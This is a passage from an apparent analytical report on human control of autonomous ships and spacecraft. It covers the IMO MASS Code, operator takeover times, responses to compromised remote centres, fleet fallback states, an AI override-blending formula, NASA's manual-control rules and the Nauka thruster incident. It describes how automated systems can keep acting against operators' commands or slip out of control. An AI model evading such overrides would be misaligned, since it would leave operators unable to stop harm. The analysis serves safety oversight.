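Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may be ashore in a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but otherwise should be on the ship. A crewless ship that rescued somebody would therefore break this rule, which IMO presumably did not intend.

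Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation and get to know the ship and the centre. The Code doesn't prevent one person from being master of several ships at once, but it suggests that a flag state may need to review its approval if a centre staffed to control one ship takes on a second.

Under a separate rule, people should not be able to control the ship from more than one place at a time, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly which place has control. Transferring control should never leave the ship uncontrolled, even during an emergency.

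SOLAS has a similar rule for engines, but it also gives priority to the engine room. The MASS Code doesn't specify whether the ship or the centre takes priority. When people are on board, the master is there to decide. If a crewless ship has two approved centres, the company has to decide in advance which one can take control from the other. Otherwise, a centre with a faulty system could keep control and the other would be unable to take over.

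### Lost links and compromised centres

A ship controlled from shore should keep its connection at full capacity after any single failure. It should monitor the quality of the connection and enter a fallback state if necessary. Its machinery must be able to support that fallback state without any connection.

When operators lose the connection to a crewless ship, they also lose the ability to override it. The AI can carry out the fallback response if it is working, but something else must do so if the AI caused the problem or failed at the same time. The Code points towards a solution but does not quite require it. Under the Code, protective measures should consist mainly of independent layers, including the fallback states. Backup systems should also cope with failures caused by flawed design or poor working methods, which a second copy of the same AI would not do. The example ship could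 meet both provisions with a simple controller that takes no orders from the AI and can slow the ship and drop the anchor.

An attacker who takes over a remote operations centre is more dangerous than a broken link, because the ship keeps receiving orders that appear genuine. Section 12.4.3 sets out what should happen:

- The company should have a means of detecting the breach early.
- A separate mechanism should cut off the centre's communications and control.
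- The ship should enter a fallback state, or somebody should take control from another place, which may be the ship itself.
- Nobody should reconnect the centre until its security has been checked and confirmed.

The separate mechanism matters most because an attacker who had compromised the centre could block an order to disconnect sent through it. But anyone who can send that order can also take ships away from their operators, and an attacker who gained access to the mechanism could put every ship connected to the centre into a fallback state at once. The mechanism therefore needs to be at least as well protected as the centre.

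### When several ships have the same fault

The Code has one sentence on faults that affect several ships. Under section 13.4.4, abnormal conditions "concerning more than one MASS" should count as alarms. An alarm is a high-priority alert, and on a ship's bridge it calls for immediate attention and action. Operators who watch several ships should also be able to sort alerts by ship and pass some of the ships to a colleague.

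Suppose a company runs twelve copies of the example ship from one centre. An update makes the AI underestimate how much room the ships need to turn. Two of them stray from their planned tracks on the same morning, and the centre's staff receive an alarm. Nothing in the Code, its appendix or its two annexes requires anyone to stop the other ten ships, or to warn other companies that use the same software.

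A few provisions could lead to action, but most are slower or concern something else:

- A ship should have an extra survey after a software update that may affect security or stability, or after repairs to a serious defect. The survey covers that ship only.
- If a remote operations centre loses its certificate for one ship, the flag state that issued it should review the ship's own certificate and any others it has issued for the centre. This covers faults at the centre, but not a fault in software on ships run from different centres.
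- A company's emergency procedures should include suspending operations if necessary. This could justify stopping the whole fleet, but the decision is left to the company.

A flag state that wanted to stop every affected ship might also have trouble finding them. The certificate forms in the appendix have fields for listing and describing the main autonomous systems, but none for the software version. Ships running the same AI may be registered in several countries, each with its own records. After the Dali accident, the NTSB had to ask the shipbuilder to find the other ships with the same engine and shutdown setting. A similar search for software would be easier if the certificate included the version number.

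The Code provides a fallback state for each ship, which a fleet stop would need, but it does not require a centre to have enough operators to help all its ships at once. If the company's centre has four operators on duty, stopping the fleet would give each of them three ships. Some might be in the open sea and could wait, but two ships in narrow channels would be too many for one person.

### Responsibility without the means to use it

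IMO makes the master responsible for the ship, but a master ashore knows only what the systems report and can do only what they allow. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar da Luz warns that this could produce a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for a ship without the information, time, authority or equipment to control it. He distinguishes this gap from legal liability for an accident, which the Code does not settle.

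The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires flag states to exercise effective control over their ships and to require masters to help people in danger at sea. If the example ship is sailing without a crew and comes across people in the water, its master can steer towards them from shore, but there is nobody on board to throw them a line.

Under the Code, the ship's design has to make up for the missing crew. Any rescue equipment on board should work safely with or without a crew, and the ship should be able to house the people it rescues and let them talk to the centre. The provisions on oversight and override serve the same purpose. Da Luz accepts that they begin to define the conditions for real control, but wants evidence that they work in practice.

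The Code's provisions on the information operators receive are stronger than those on the time they have to intervene. Operators should get one alert for each situation if practicable, with enough detail to understand the situation's consequences. That would have helped the crew of the Viking Sky, who faced many alarms at once. Ships should also keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct human actions and automated decisions. Investigators could then find out whether an operator had a realistic chance to intervene.

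But the provisions on time use words like "ample" and "sufficient", which a company and an accident investigator may interpret very differently. A flag state applying the Code should reject a time limit as short as the six seconds allowed on the Dali for cancelling the engine shutdown, though the text does not require it to.

Testing could settle the question for each ship. Under the code, remote operators should take part in trials under realistic conditions before the ship is certified, and simulations should not replace full-scale tests. An annex lists what the test plan should consider, including faults, unexpected inputs and fallback states, but does not mention overrides. A surveyor would presumably check that the override switch works, but the list does not include a test of whether an operator who has been monitoring an uneventful voyage for hours can understand a sudden fault and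 use the switch in time.

### The route to a mandatory code

IMO plans to learn from the voluntary Code before making a binding one. Its Maritime Safety Committee agreed in May 2026 to hold an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the rules work in practice. The working group then ran out of time to decide how the phase would operate, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

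That task passed to the committee's next session, MSC 112. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) dates the session 14 to 18 December 2026, so the framework will not exist before then. The working group's draft instructions include designing a reporting form and planning a database for the results.

Japan has already suggested a standard feedback form with three categories, and South Korea has proposed a three-stage process modelled on the one for IMO's ballast water convention. The industry association One Sea wanted standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations were concerned about the burden on developing countries, and others thought the Code did not deal with communications networks well enough.

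How much IMO learns about overrides will depend on the data it collects. Da Luz argues that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages. He wants tests of handovers between centres, weak connections, alerts from several ships at once, and overrides under time pressure. If the form covered only accidents and completed voyages, it would miss most of this. The form should also record the software version, so that IMO could spot the same fault on ships owned by different companies.

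IMO acknowledges that few ships currently operate remotely or without a crew, so there may not be many to learn from, although the number of successful trials is growing. The current stage of Japan's main project, MEGURI 2040, uses four vessels and two remote operations centres.

IMO expects to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, through a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption, and may revisit that target. Until a mandatory code takes effect, each flag state decides how much of the current code to apply to its ships.

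## Ships supervised from shore: how long a person needs to take over

Shipowners have begun moving supervision ashore while crews are still on board. Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship, entered service in Norway in 2022, as did Marit and Therese, two electric ferries that carry trailers across the Oslofjord for the grocery wholesaler ASKO. Their owners intended all three to sail without crews eventually, but started with people on board while the ship manager Massterly supervised from a centre in Horten. The owner of Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel for underwater surveys, commissioned it to be operated from shore with nobody on board.

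While officers are on the bridge, they can take over from the software, so a slow response from shore does little harm. Once they leave, only the shore operator can intervene. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied leaving the wheelhouse unstaffed on inland vessels and concluded that it was not yet safe without significant safeguards. Its critical concern was a total loss of the data connection. MARIN wants a competent operator to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

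Most remote operations centres have one operator for each vessel, according to Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) in *Foundation models on the bridge*. The industry expects that one person or a small team will later supervise many vessels. Whether that can work depends largely on how quickly a person can take over.

### The time budget

A designer can turn the MASS Code's demand for "ample time" into a number by adding up four delays:

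- Detection: the time from when a hazard comes within range until an alert sounds.
- Takeover time: the time from the alert until a person understands the situation and is in effective control.
- Transmission: the time that pictures and readings take to reach the shore, and orders to reach the ship.
- The ship's response: the time from an order until the ship is clear of the hazard.

The four together must take less time than remains before harm occurs. Suppose the example ship is moving at 12 knots toward a nearly stationary hazard, such as a drifting barge, 1.5 nautical miles ahead. The ship will reach it in about 1.5 ÷ 12 hours, or 450 seconds. If the hazard is another ship approaching head-on at the same speed, the two close at 24 knots and meet in 225 seconds.

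Suppose also, for illustration, that detection takes 30 seconds, transmission 2 seconds and the turn 90 seconds. A real ship's figures would come from trials. These add up to 122 seconds, which leaves a person 328 seconds to take over and avoid the barge, but only 103 seconds to take over and avoid the oncoming ship. The other ship would normally turn as well, but a time budget based on this has no margin if the other crew has also failed to notice the danger.

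Transmission is the smallest item here, but it has no upper limit, because the connection may fail altogether.

### What captains remember

The best-documented figures for merchant ships come from the recollections of 47 master mariners, surveyed online for *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, September 2025). The study treated an ordinary ship as if it were autonomous because, to a captain resting in a cabin, the ship runs itself until a junior officer calls. The captain then has to reach the bridge, find out what is wrong and take over.

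The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and be ready to make decisions in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. They told Wróbel and colleagues that in their most recent emergency they took 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful one, they remembered taking 3.1 minutes and having 8.1 available. They apparently hurry to the bridge whatever the reason and judge the urgency once there.

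Some captains reported needing longer than these averages, which suggest a comfortable margin of about five minutes even in the worst events. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest answers were as high as ten. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes. The correlation between a captain's experience and the time they reported was almost exactly zero.

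Wróbel and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the figures. The sample is tiny compared with the number of captains worldwide, only 37 people answered every question, and all the times are recollections. People probably remember stressful minutes poorly. Captains who arrived too late to save their ships may also be less likely to answer such a survey, which would make the margin look larger than it is.

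A shore operator does not have to walk to the bridge, but may not be ready to take over much sooner than the captains were. The operator would lack the help the captains had from an officer who had been watching and could explain the situation. Of 37 captains describing their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover had been effective. Only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms, and 11 called the alarms ineffective. An operator who takes over from software would depend on alarms and displays, at least at first.

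When Wróbel and colleagues asked why captains get called to the bridge, nobody mentioned fire. Fire came up only when they asked about the most stressful event. This is particularly relevant to a ship-wide AI. A designer who asked experienced seafarers when the AI should call for help could get a list that omits one of the most dangerous situations.

### What the experiments measured

There are fewer experiments on takeover, and most use simulators. Christensen and colleagues cite early results from highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that a person needs more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. This is a lower limit for somebody already at the controls.

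*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested which conditions make a takeover go badly. A preprint with the same title (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023) describes the design. The 32 participants, either experienced navigators or video gamers, watched one or three simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes. They then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical situation, with or without decision-support software.

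Participants did worse with three ships, with less time, and without the decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. The experimenters set the limits of 20 and 60 seconds, so the results don't show how long a person needs to take over. But performance differed between these two short limits, which is a reason to state a limit in seconds when approving a ship.

The table below puts these takeover times into the budget for the example ship, with the other delays still at 122 seconds.

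| Takeover time | Source of the figure | Total | Fixed hazard, 450 seconds away | Oncoming ship, 225 seconds away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | Experiments on inland vessels, lower limit | 142 seconds | 308 seconds to spare | 83 seconds to spare |
| 174 seconds | Captains' average for emergencies | 296 seconds | 154 seconds to spare | 71 seconds late |
| 300 seconds | Nine of the 47 captains | 422 seconds | 28 seconds to spare | 197 seconds late |
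| 600 seconds | Slowest captains | 722 seconds | 272 seconds late | 497 seconds late |

An operator at the desk might be able to deal with the oncoming ship in time, but somebody called from another room probably would not. A company that lets operators leave the desk would need software that detects hazards much further away than 1.5 miles or acts without an operator.

### Why people monitor reliable automation badly

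People who supervise automation that rarely fails have almost nothing to do, and their attention drifts. Wróbel and colleagues trace this idea to research on "highway hypnosis" in drivers and describe it as widely accepted. If the software on one ship needed help once every 200 hours, an operator working eight-hour watches would go about 25 watches between calls and would have to stay alert for weeks while nothing went wrong.

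An operator who has not been paying attention also does not know how the situation developed. When an alarm sounds, the operator sees where a fishing boat is now, but not that it has kept changing course for the past ten minutes, as an officer watching it would know. Because reliable software does the steering, operators get little practice at it, yet they must take over in the worst conditions.

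The experimental evidence on vigilance at sea is weaker than this account might suggest. In the simulator study, longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, which is evidence against the simple view that bored operators fail. But the longest monitoring period was 30 minutes, a sixteenth of an eight-hour watch, and participants in an experiment have good reason to expect that something will happen.

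Operators on shore also face problems other than boredom. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes simulator trials in which six people supervised crewless cargo ships from a shore station. The main problems included limits on what the operators could perceive from shore, even though the prototype used a full ship's bridge system. Six people are too few to estimate how often such problems would occur.

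One way to shorten the takeover is to have a person watch the software the whole time, able to step in at any stage. *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024), a method for assessing the risks of autonomous ships, calls this "active human supervisory control". It helps when time is short, because the person already knows what is going on. But it takes up one person's attention for each ship, which conflicts with the plan to have one person supervise several.

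### One centre and three ships

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned a study of that plan, called SAFEMASS, from the classification society DNV GL. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) describes three hypothetical crewless container ships, identical and each 80 metres long, sailing between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn. The crossing takes about five hours and passes through some of Scandinavia's busiest waters. Two people in Gothenburg supervise all three ships, one for navigation and one for the engines.

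Øie and colleagues gathered experts for a two-day workshop, listed 50 hazards, and built a fault tree from 45 of them. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back through the failures that could cause it. The accident here is a failure to avoid a collision, and the tree has five main branches:

- The ship fails to detect an object.
- It detects the object but misjudges what it is or what it will do.
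- It understands the situation but plans the wrong manoeuvre.
- It plans the right manoeuvre but fails to carry it out.
- The centre can no longer supervise, and the ship fails to enter a fallback state.

In each of the first four branches, the operator backs up the software. The operator can fail by not noticing that the software has gone wrong, or by noticing but being unable to do any better. For example, an operator ashore who has to find an object that the ship's sensors missed has mostly the same sensor data to work with.

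The two layers are less independent than they look, since the operator usually relies on the software to raise an alarm. Øie and colleagues gave no probabilities because they had no valid data, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the effect. If the software missed one dangerous object in 1,000 but always raised an alarm when it was unsure, and the operator then failed one time in ten, one object in 10,000 would get past both. Without an alarm, the operator would have to happen to be watching the right ship. An operator dividing attention equally between three ships would be looking elsewhere two-thirds of the time, and about one object in 1,500 would get past both.

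Confidently misidentifying an object is worse than failing to identify it. Software that can't classify an object can alert a person, but if it mistakes a fishing vessel for a cargo ship, it predicts the wrong movements and nobody receives a warning. The imagined ships could not always detect when their own performance had deteriorated, so the most dangerous failures could go unreported.

The operator's task is hardest when the failure comes late. If the software detects another ship and plans a turn, but the turn fails, the operator has to identify every vessel nearby, work out what each will do, and choose a new manoeuvre with the least time left. If a mechanical fault caused the failure, the operator may not be able to steer either. Øie and colleagues suggest a separate emergency steering system for such cases.

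The fifth branch includes ordinary absences as well as power cuts and lost connections. Øie and colleagues consider it far more likely that an operator will leave for lunch or the toilet than that a fire will empty the building. The engine operator could watch the navigation screens during such a break, but only with suitable training and instructions.

### When several ships need help together

With two operators on duty, the SAFEMASS centre could directly control only one of its three ships at a time. If one ship had a serious equipment failure while the other two were in heavy traffic, the operators would have to choose which ships to leave to their software.

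When several ships wait for one operator, the wait quickly uses up the time budget. Suppose the operator needs one minute to understand each ship's situation and four more to bring it clear. The first ship has a person in control after one minute, the second after six, and the third after eleven. If each ship were 450 seconds from a fixed hazard and the other delays were the same as before, the second would exceed its budget by 32 seconds. The third would have hit the hazard before the operator looked at it.

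Simultaneous alerts may not be rare, because heavy snow or a bad software update could cause all three ships to send one within the same few minutes. A company that based its staffing on the average number of alerts would have too few people at such times.

The SAFEMASS study describes several measures to prevent the queue. The company could schedule voyages so that no two ships enter port together, limit how many may be under manual control at once, and keep another operator on call. Operators could also take manual control at regular intervals during normal voyages to preserve their skills. The on-call operator helps least in a sudden emergency because they would need time to take over, just as the captains in the survey needed several minutes.

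### Fallback for the whole fleet

The study's fourth risk control option covers cases where these measures fail. Every ship in the fleet should be able to enter at any time a fallback state, which the study calls a minimum risk condition. These states include holding position, anchoring, limping to a safe place and running the ship ashore in a controlled way. A ship in busy waters should have at least two of them available. A last resort must be a state that the ship can sustain indefinitely.

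Øie and colleagues propose that all ships enter a fallback state if they lose the communications link or if the centre becomes unavailable, for instance in a power cut. An authority lease would work similarly, because the AI's permission would expire if nobody renewed it. Øie and colleagues also suggest that a serious event on one ship could send the others into a fallback state, so that the operators could concentrate on the ship in trouble. They also propose an emergency stop button at the centre for the whole fleet. The study's summary recommends this button outright, but its detailed list recommends only that companies consider it.

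The more cautious wording seems right, because the hypothetical ships might not be able to respond to the button on their own. Øie and colleagues assume that the ships can't always stop or enter a minimum risk condition without an operator's help. If the operator pressed the button on such a fleet, three ships might need help at the same time, causing the overload that the button is meant to prevent. Øie and colleagues also say that a last resort should not depend solely on operators. Nobody should connect a ship to a fleet-wide button until it has been shown to meet this principle.

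The button should also make each ship choose from its own list of fallback states. A ship crossing a shipping lane, for instance, should probably clear the lane before it stops.

### The US Navy's drone boats

Two accidents in US Navy tests show what can go wrong around an autonomous boat that has stopped or is supposed to be inactive. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a test off California, and another had run into it while officials were trying to fix the software. In an earlier test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, whose captain ended up in the water and was rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

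Reuters' account describes what the boats did but does not establish that any of them ignored a stop command, so it is poor evidence about how reliable stop controls are. It is better evidence about what a stop has to achieve. A stationary boat is safe only if the other boats avoid it, so a fallback state for one vessel has to include a warning to the others. A boat under tow needs its propulsion physically disconnected, because idle software can start again.

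### Software that buys time

A ship could also move away from danger while waiting for a person to take over. Christensen and colleagues built a system for this that uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers in text. Ordinary collision-avoidance software calculates distances and courses, but it doesn't account for the meaning of what is in view, such as a blue and white flag on a buoy, which signals that there may be divers in the water.

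The system works in several steps after an alert:

1. Software takes one image from a forward-facing camera and marks which parts of it are water.
2. It generates short, straight paths ahead of the boat, and discards any that leave the water or pass too close to something else.
3. It draws up to 15 of the remaining paths on the image and numbers them. Zero means holding position.
4. The model chooses one number and gives a brief reason, which the operator ashore can read.
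5. The boat follows that path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

If the model returns no answer or an invalid one, or has no path to choose from, the boat holds position and notifies the centre. The model can only choose manoeuvres from a list and can't change the voyage plan. This limits the damage from a bad answer but also rules out any good manoeuvre that isn't on the list.

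Christensen and colleagues tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The fires and signs were AI edits to real photographs. Another AI model scored the models' descriptions of each scene from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds, while the slowest version of GPT-5 took 59 seconds to reach 0.87. The models had most trouble with small, inconspicuous hazards. About 64 per cent of the answers on diver flags were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with about 1 per cent of those on fires.

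Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model, with three votes per scene, chose an option that the judges broadly accepted in 27 of the 40 scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 18 scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard was acceptable in 20. The model did better than these fixed rules, but the confidence intervals overlap.

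In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the chosen path took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer. Results for the chosen path ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. After the first ten seconds, the boat was on average slightly closer to the fire than when it started.

The team then made five runs with a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour. A person raised each alert by hand, the model took about 30 seconds to choose, and an operator ashore took over with a joystick and stopped the boat at the dock. The whole sequence worked. Operators asked for a permanent display of who was in control, shorter text, and hazard labels on the camera picture so they would not have to look back and forth between the picture and a map.

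The joystick override has a detail that matters if the software is faulty. The boat combines the two sets of commands with this formula:

combined force = (1 − α) × software's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

The factor α rises from 0 to 1 as control passes to the operator. At the start, the software's command has full weight and the operator's has half. If the software commanded full force forward and the operator commanded full force backward, the boat would still push forward at half force. The two commands would cancel out when α reached one-third, and the software would lose all influence only when α reached 1. By this formula, the operator's authority becomes dominant only after α passes one-third, although Christensen and colleagues describe it as dominant without that condition.

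Gradual blending makes sense when the software is working. It gives a smooth handover, and the boat can return to autonomous control if the connection drops halfway through. An operator who is overriding a faulty AI needs a separate control that removes the AI's commands at once.

Christensen and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. It has one camera, doesn't revise its choice, and has not been tested at night, in glare or in heavy rain. Newer models may well recognise a diver flag more often than those of 2025, but they would not widen the camera's view. The team also accessed its models over the internet, so a ship that lost its connection would lose the model and could only hold position.

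A cargo ship's speed is a further obstacle to using the system. The tests assumed a boat starting from rest, but the example ship, moving at 12 knots, would travel about 185 metres in the 30 seconds the model took to choose. A simpler controller would have to start slowing the ship as soon as the alert sounded, before the model had chosen.

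## Crewed spacecraft: NASA's override rule and the Nauka thruster firing

Software has long done much of the piloting on crewed spacecraft, and astronauts may have to overrule it. This arrangement is new to ships. NASA's technical standard NASA-STD-8719.29 sets out when astronauts must be able to overrule the software. The standard applies to crewed spacecraft that the agency develops, operates or uses for its own missions (NASA, 2023). NASA copied the requirements unchanged from an earlier directive and left many of its experts' comments for a later revision, which should also take account of its commercial partners.

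### What the standard requires

Four requirements matter most for overriding software:

- The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft and its subsystems wherever the mission needs it, or wherever it would prevent a catastrophic event or an early return to Earth (4.4.1).
- The crew must be able to override higher-level software by hand, for example when it changes the spacecraft's mode or starts an abort. The exception is when the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophic event (4.4.2).
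- The crew must be able to control the flight path and attitude (the direction the spacecraft points) by hand. The exception is the climb through the atmosphere, if heat and structural limits leave nothing to gain from it (4.5.1).
- Any function whose loss would be catastrophic must be able to work without help from Earth (4.3.9).

A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or an unplanned loss of a major part of the spacecraft that could do so.

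NASA's fourth requirement, "autonomous operation", means that the spacecraft can operate independently of Earth, with or without the crew's involvement. A spacecraft could meet this requirement even if an astronaut adjusted the oxygen supply by hand.

The "higher-level software" in the second requirement resembles a ship-wide AI. A shipping rule with the same wording would cover the AI's decisions about power and fire protection, whereas the MASS Code's specific override rule covers only navigation. NASA expects designers' own analysis to show that such software needs an override, but requires one anyway because it considers software at this level so critical.

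On a typical spacecraft, navigation software works out where the craft is, guidance software chooses a path, and the flight control system moves the craft along it. For manual control of the flight path, the standard requires at least that the crew can bypass the guidance software and command the flight control system directly. A separate flight control system is better, because it also works if the first one has failed. Choosing from options that the guidance software offers does not count as manual control. By that test, a captain who could only pick one of three routes proposed by the AI would not have manual control of the ship.

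NASA also requires that the crew be able to fly the spacecraft well. Displays, windows or other instruments must show pilots what their commands are doing, and the spacecraft's handling must rate in the best band of the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate aircraft. A flag state could similarly have officers steer an AI-run ship by hand during its trials and rate how it responds.

### Where the requirements conflict

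If a rocket is about to fail during launch, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically, because people are sometimes too slow. But a false alarm would pull the crew away from a healthy rocket, so they must be able to override an automatic abort if there is a safe way to do it. The crew and the ground controllers must each also be able to start an abort, because they will probably have more data than the automatic system.

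An override can also cause an accident if somebody uses it by mistake. The standard requires a spacecraft to survive at least one inadvertent action by an operator, even after another system has failed. A single unprotected button that took the flight controls away from the software might break that rule. A cover over the button, or a second button to confirm, would help, but either would slow the override.

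NASA requires that people outside a crewed spacecraft be able to operate it remotely when that would prevent a catastrophe, for instance if the crew has moved to another vehicle. But the spacecraft must also be able to operate independently of Earth, so the functions that keep the crew alive can't depend on remote control.

The override rule makes an exception when changing to manual control would be catastrophic. Designers could therefore avoid providing any override by building a spacecraft that nobody could fly by hand. But the spacecraft program has to agree with NASA's Technical Authorities, who are funded separately from it, on how it will apply the rule, and record the result in its certification plan. The requirement for manual flight control also has a narrower exception, based on physical limits during ascent, which designers can't qualify for merely by choosing to automate everything.

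On a ship, the exception should apply to specific moments, not whole functions. Suppose the example ship's AI is connecting a generator to the switchboard when an engineer takes over. The generator has to be in step with the others before its breaker closes, so a change of control just then could damage it or black out the ship. The power management system could finish the connection and hand over a few seconds later. A flag state could check a list of such moments and the longest delay each could cause.

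### Prescribed control or calculated reliability

Spacecraft designers have argued since at least the 1980s about how much control to give the crew. Rules can require manual control, or they can set a limit on risk and let designers choose how to meet it. NASA does both. *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) gives the risk thresholds for the first two Artemis Moon landings as a 1-in-40 chance of losing the crew during lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. A lander whose estimated risk met those thresholds would still need manual controls.

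The best argument for relying on analysis is that manual control has its own risks. People misread instruments and take over from software that was working. Extra systems also add weight and complexity, and NASA acknowledges in its standard that a spacecraft designed to tolerate more failures may be less safe overall.

Yuri Semenov, the chief designer of the Soviet shuttle Buran, made this case to Communist Party officials. In an interview quoted in Rambler's *У NASA и SpaceX возникли разногласия по управлению лунным модулем*, he recalled that the cosmonauts Igor Volk and Alexei Leonov wanted to fly the craft by hand and had complained about him to the party's Central Committee. Semenov kept manual control only as a backup for situations the automation couldn't handle. On 15 November 1988, Buran landed automatically in gusts of up to 20 metres per second and stopped 3 metres from the runway's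 centreline. It never flew again, and one good landing is weak evidence about rare failures.

The case for requiring manual control is that an analysis covers only the failures somebody has thought of. NASA says that calculated risks depend on assumptions and can't by themselves show that a system is safe. It also says that it is very hard to prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour. A pilot looking out of the window might avoid a mistake that a second computer running the same program would probably repeat.

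Experience supports both sides. NASA's Inspector General, quoted in The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, notes that the crews of all six Apollo landings used manual control. This is weaker evidence if the astronauts normally flew the last part of the descent by hand, as Rambler's account suggests. According to ArcaMax, manual control helped astronauts on Boeing's Starliner deal with a fault in flight, while SpaceX's Crew Dragon has made all its dockings with the space station automatically.

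A small calculation shows where the two sides really differ. Let p be the chance that the automation fails fatally on a given landing, and s the share of those failures from which the crew could recover. Let w be the chance that the crew take over without needing to, and c the chance that doing so causes a crash. Manual control makes landings safer if

p × s > w × c

Suppose the crew could recover from half of the failures, but would take over needlessly on one landing in 100 and crash in one in 20 of those needless takeovers. These figures are invented.

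| Fatal failures of the automation | Crashes per 10,000 landings without manual control | Crashes per 10,000 landings with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5.5 |

Manual control nearly halves the number of crashes if the automation is poor, but makes them more than five times as common if it is excellent. For a new spacecraft, nobody knows how good the automation is. It would take about 3,000 landings without a fatal failure to be 95 per cent confident that the fatal failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. Simulations and component tests can provide some of the missing evidence, but they rely on the same assumptions that are in doubt.

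This favours requiring manual control for a new system and relaxing the rule once the system has a track record. A ship-wide AI would be a new system, although ships could build up a track record much faster than spacecraft. Twelve ships each making 250 passages a year would complete 3,000. But a major software update would make much of that record out of date.

### The Starship lander

SpaceX is building a version of its Starship to land astronauts on the Moon. *NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, an audit that NASA's Inspector General published on 10 March 2026, found that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the company's proposed landing met the intent of the manual control requirement. The Inspector General's office (NASA OIG) has since repeated that finding.

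According to the audit, NASA holds that astronauts must be able to take manual control in every phase of flight. The audit treats this as a key part of certifying the lander, and warns that too much automation could prevent the crew from intervening and lead to their deaths. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026) reports that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed "a worsening trend".

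SpaceX has committed to meeting the requirement, according to a passage of the audit in Dnevnik.hr's *Američki lunarni plan pod pritiskom*. The dispute is therefore about what counts as manual control. Press accounts of the audit don't describe the proposed controls, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. If the crew could only approve or reject landing sites chosen by the software, SpaceX's design would clearly not meet NASA's standard.

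The argument for automating this landing is reasonable. Starship is 52 metres tall, and NASA requires it to tolerate a slope of only 8 degrees in a region where some slopes reach 20. Software with good sensors might judge the ground better than a pilot in a cabin at the top. But the pilot might notice a boulder that the software had mistaken for a shadow. Nobody has landed anything like Starship on the Moon, so the two have not been compared in practice.

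SpaceX and NASA had a similar argument about Crew Dragon a decade ago. NASA wanted pilots to have direct control, while SpaceX preferred automation and touchscreens. Former astronaut Garrett Reisman helped them reach a compromise that let crews fly by touchscreen, according to Dnevnik.hr. NASA also granted Dragon a waiver from the manual control requirement, presumably because the touchscreens did not fully meet it.

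The Inspector General thinks SpaceX might ask for another waiver. If NASA and SpaceX haven't agreed by the lander's critical design review, they may have to accept automation as the only way to land, or make late and expensive changes. SpacePolicyOnline notes that Dragon had flown cargo for years before it carried people, and Starship's lander won't have that history. NASA requires an uncrewed demonstration mission first, but one success would provide little evidence about rare failures. The mission would also test the automatic landing but not a pilot's use of the manual controls.

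The audit recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed. The dispute appears unresolved. NASA has since revised its plans. Either SpaceX's lander or Blue Origin's could now make the first landing in 2028, and SpaceX has added two demonstrations of its crew cabin. NASA's description of these changes does not mention manual control. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions on manual control when the audit came out.

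A shipowner ordering an AI-run ship would face the same deadline. Adding a switch between the AI and the steering gear is cheap while the ship is still a drawing but expensive after the yard has installed the cables. The flag state should approve the overrides before construction starts.

### The day Nauka turned the space station

A good rule on manual control doesn't help if the crew's controls don't work on the machine causing the trouble. This happened on the International Space Station on 29 July 2021. The Russian laboratory module Nauka docked at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern time (NASA, 2021), and cosmonauts began checking the connection for leaks.

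About three hours later, as the crew prepared to open Nauka's hatch, the module began firing its thrusters. Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021) reports that the station started to drift at 12:34 p.m. and that mission control in Houston declared a loss of attitude control at 12:42. NASA's first statement said its controllers noticed the firing at 12:45.

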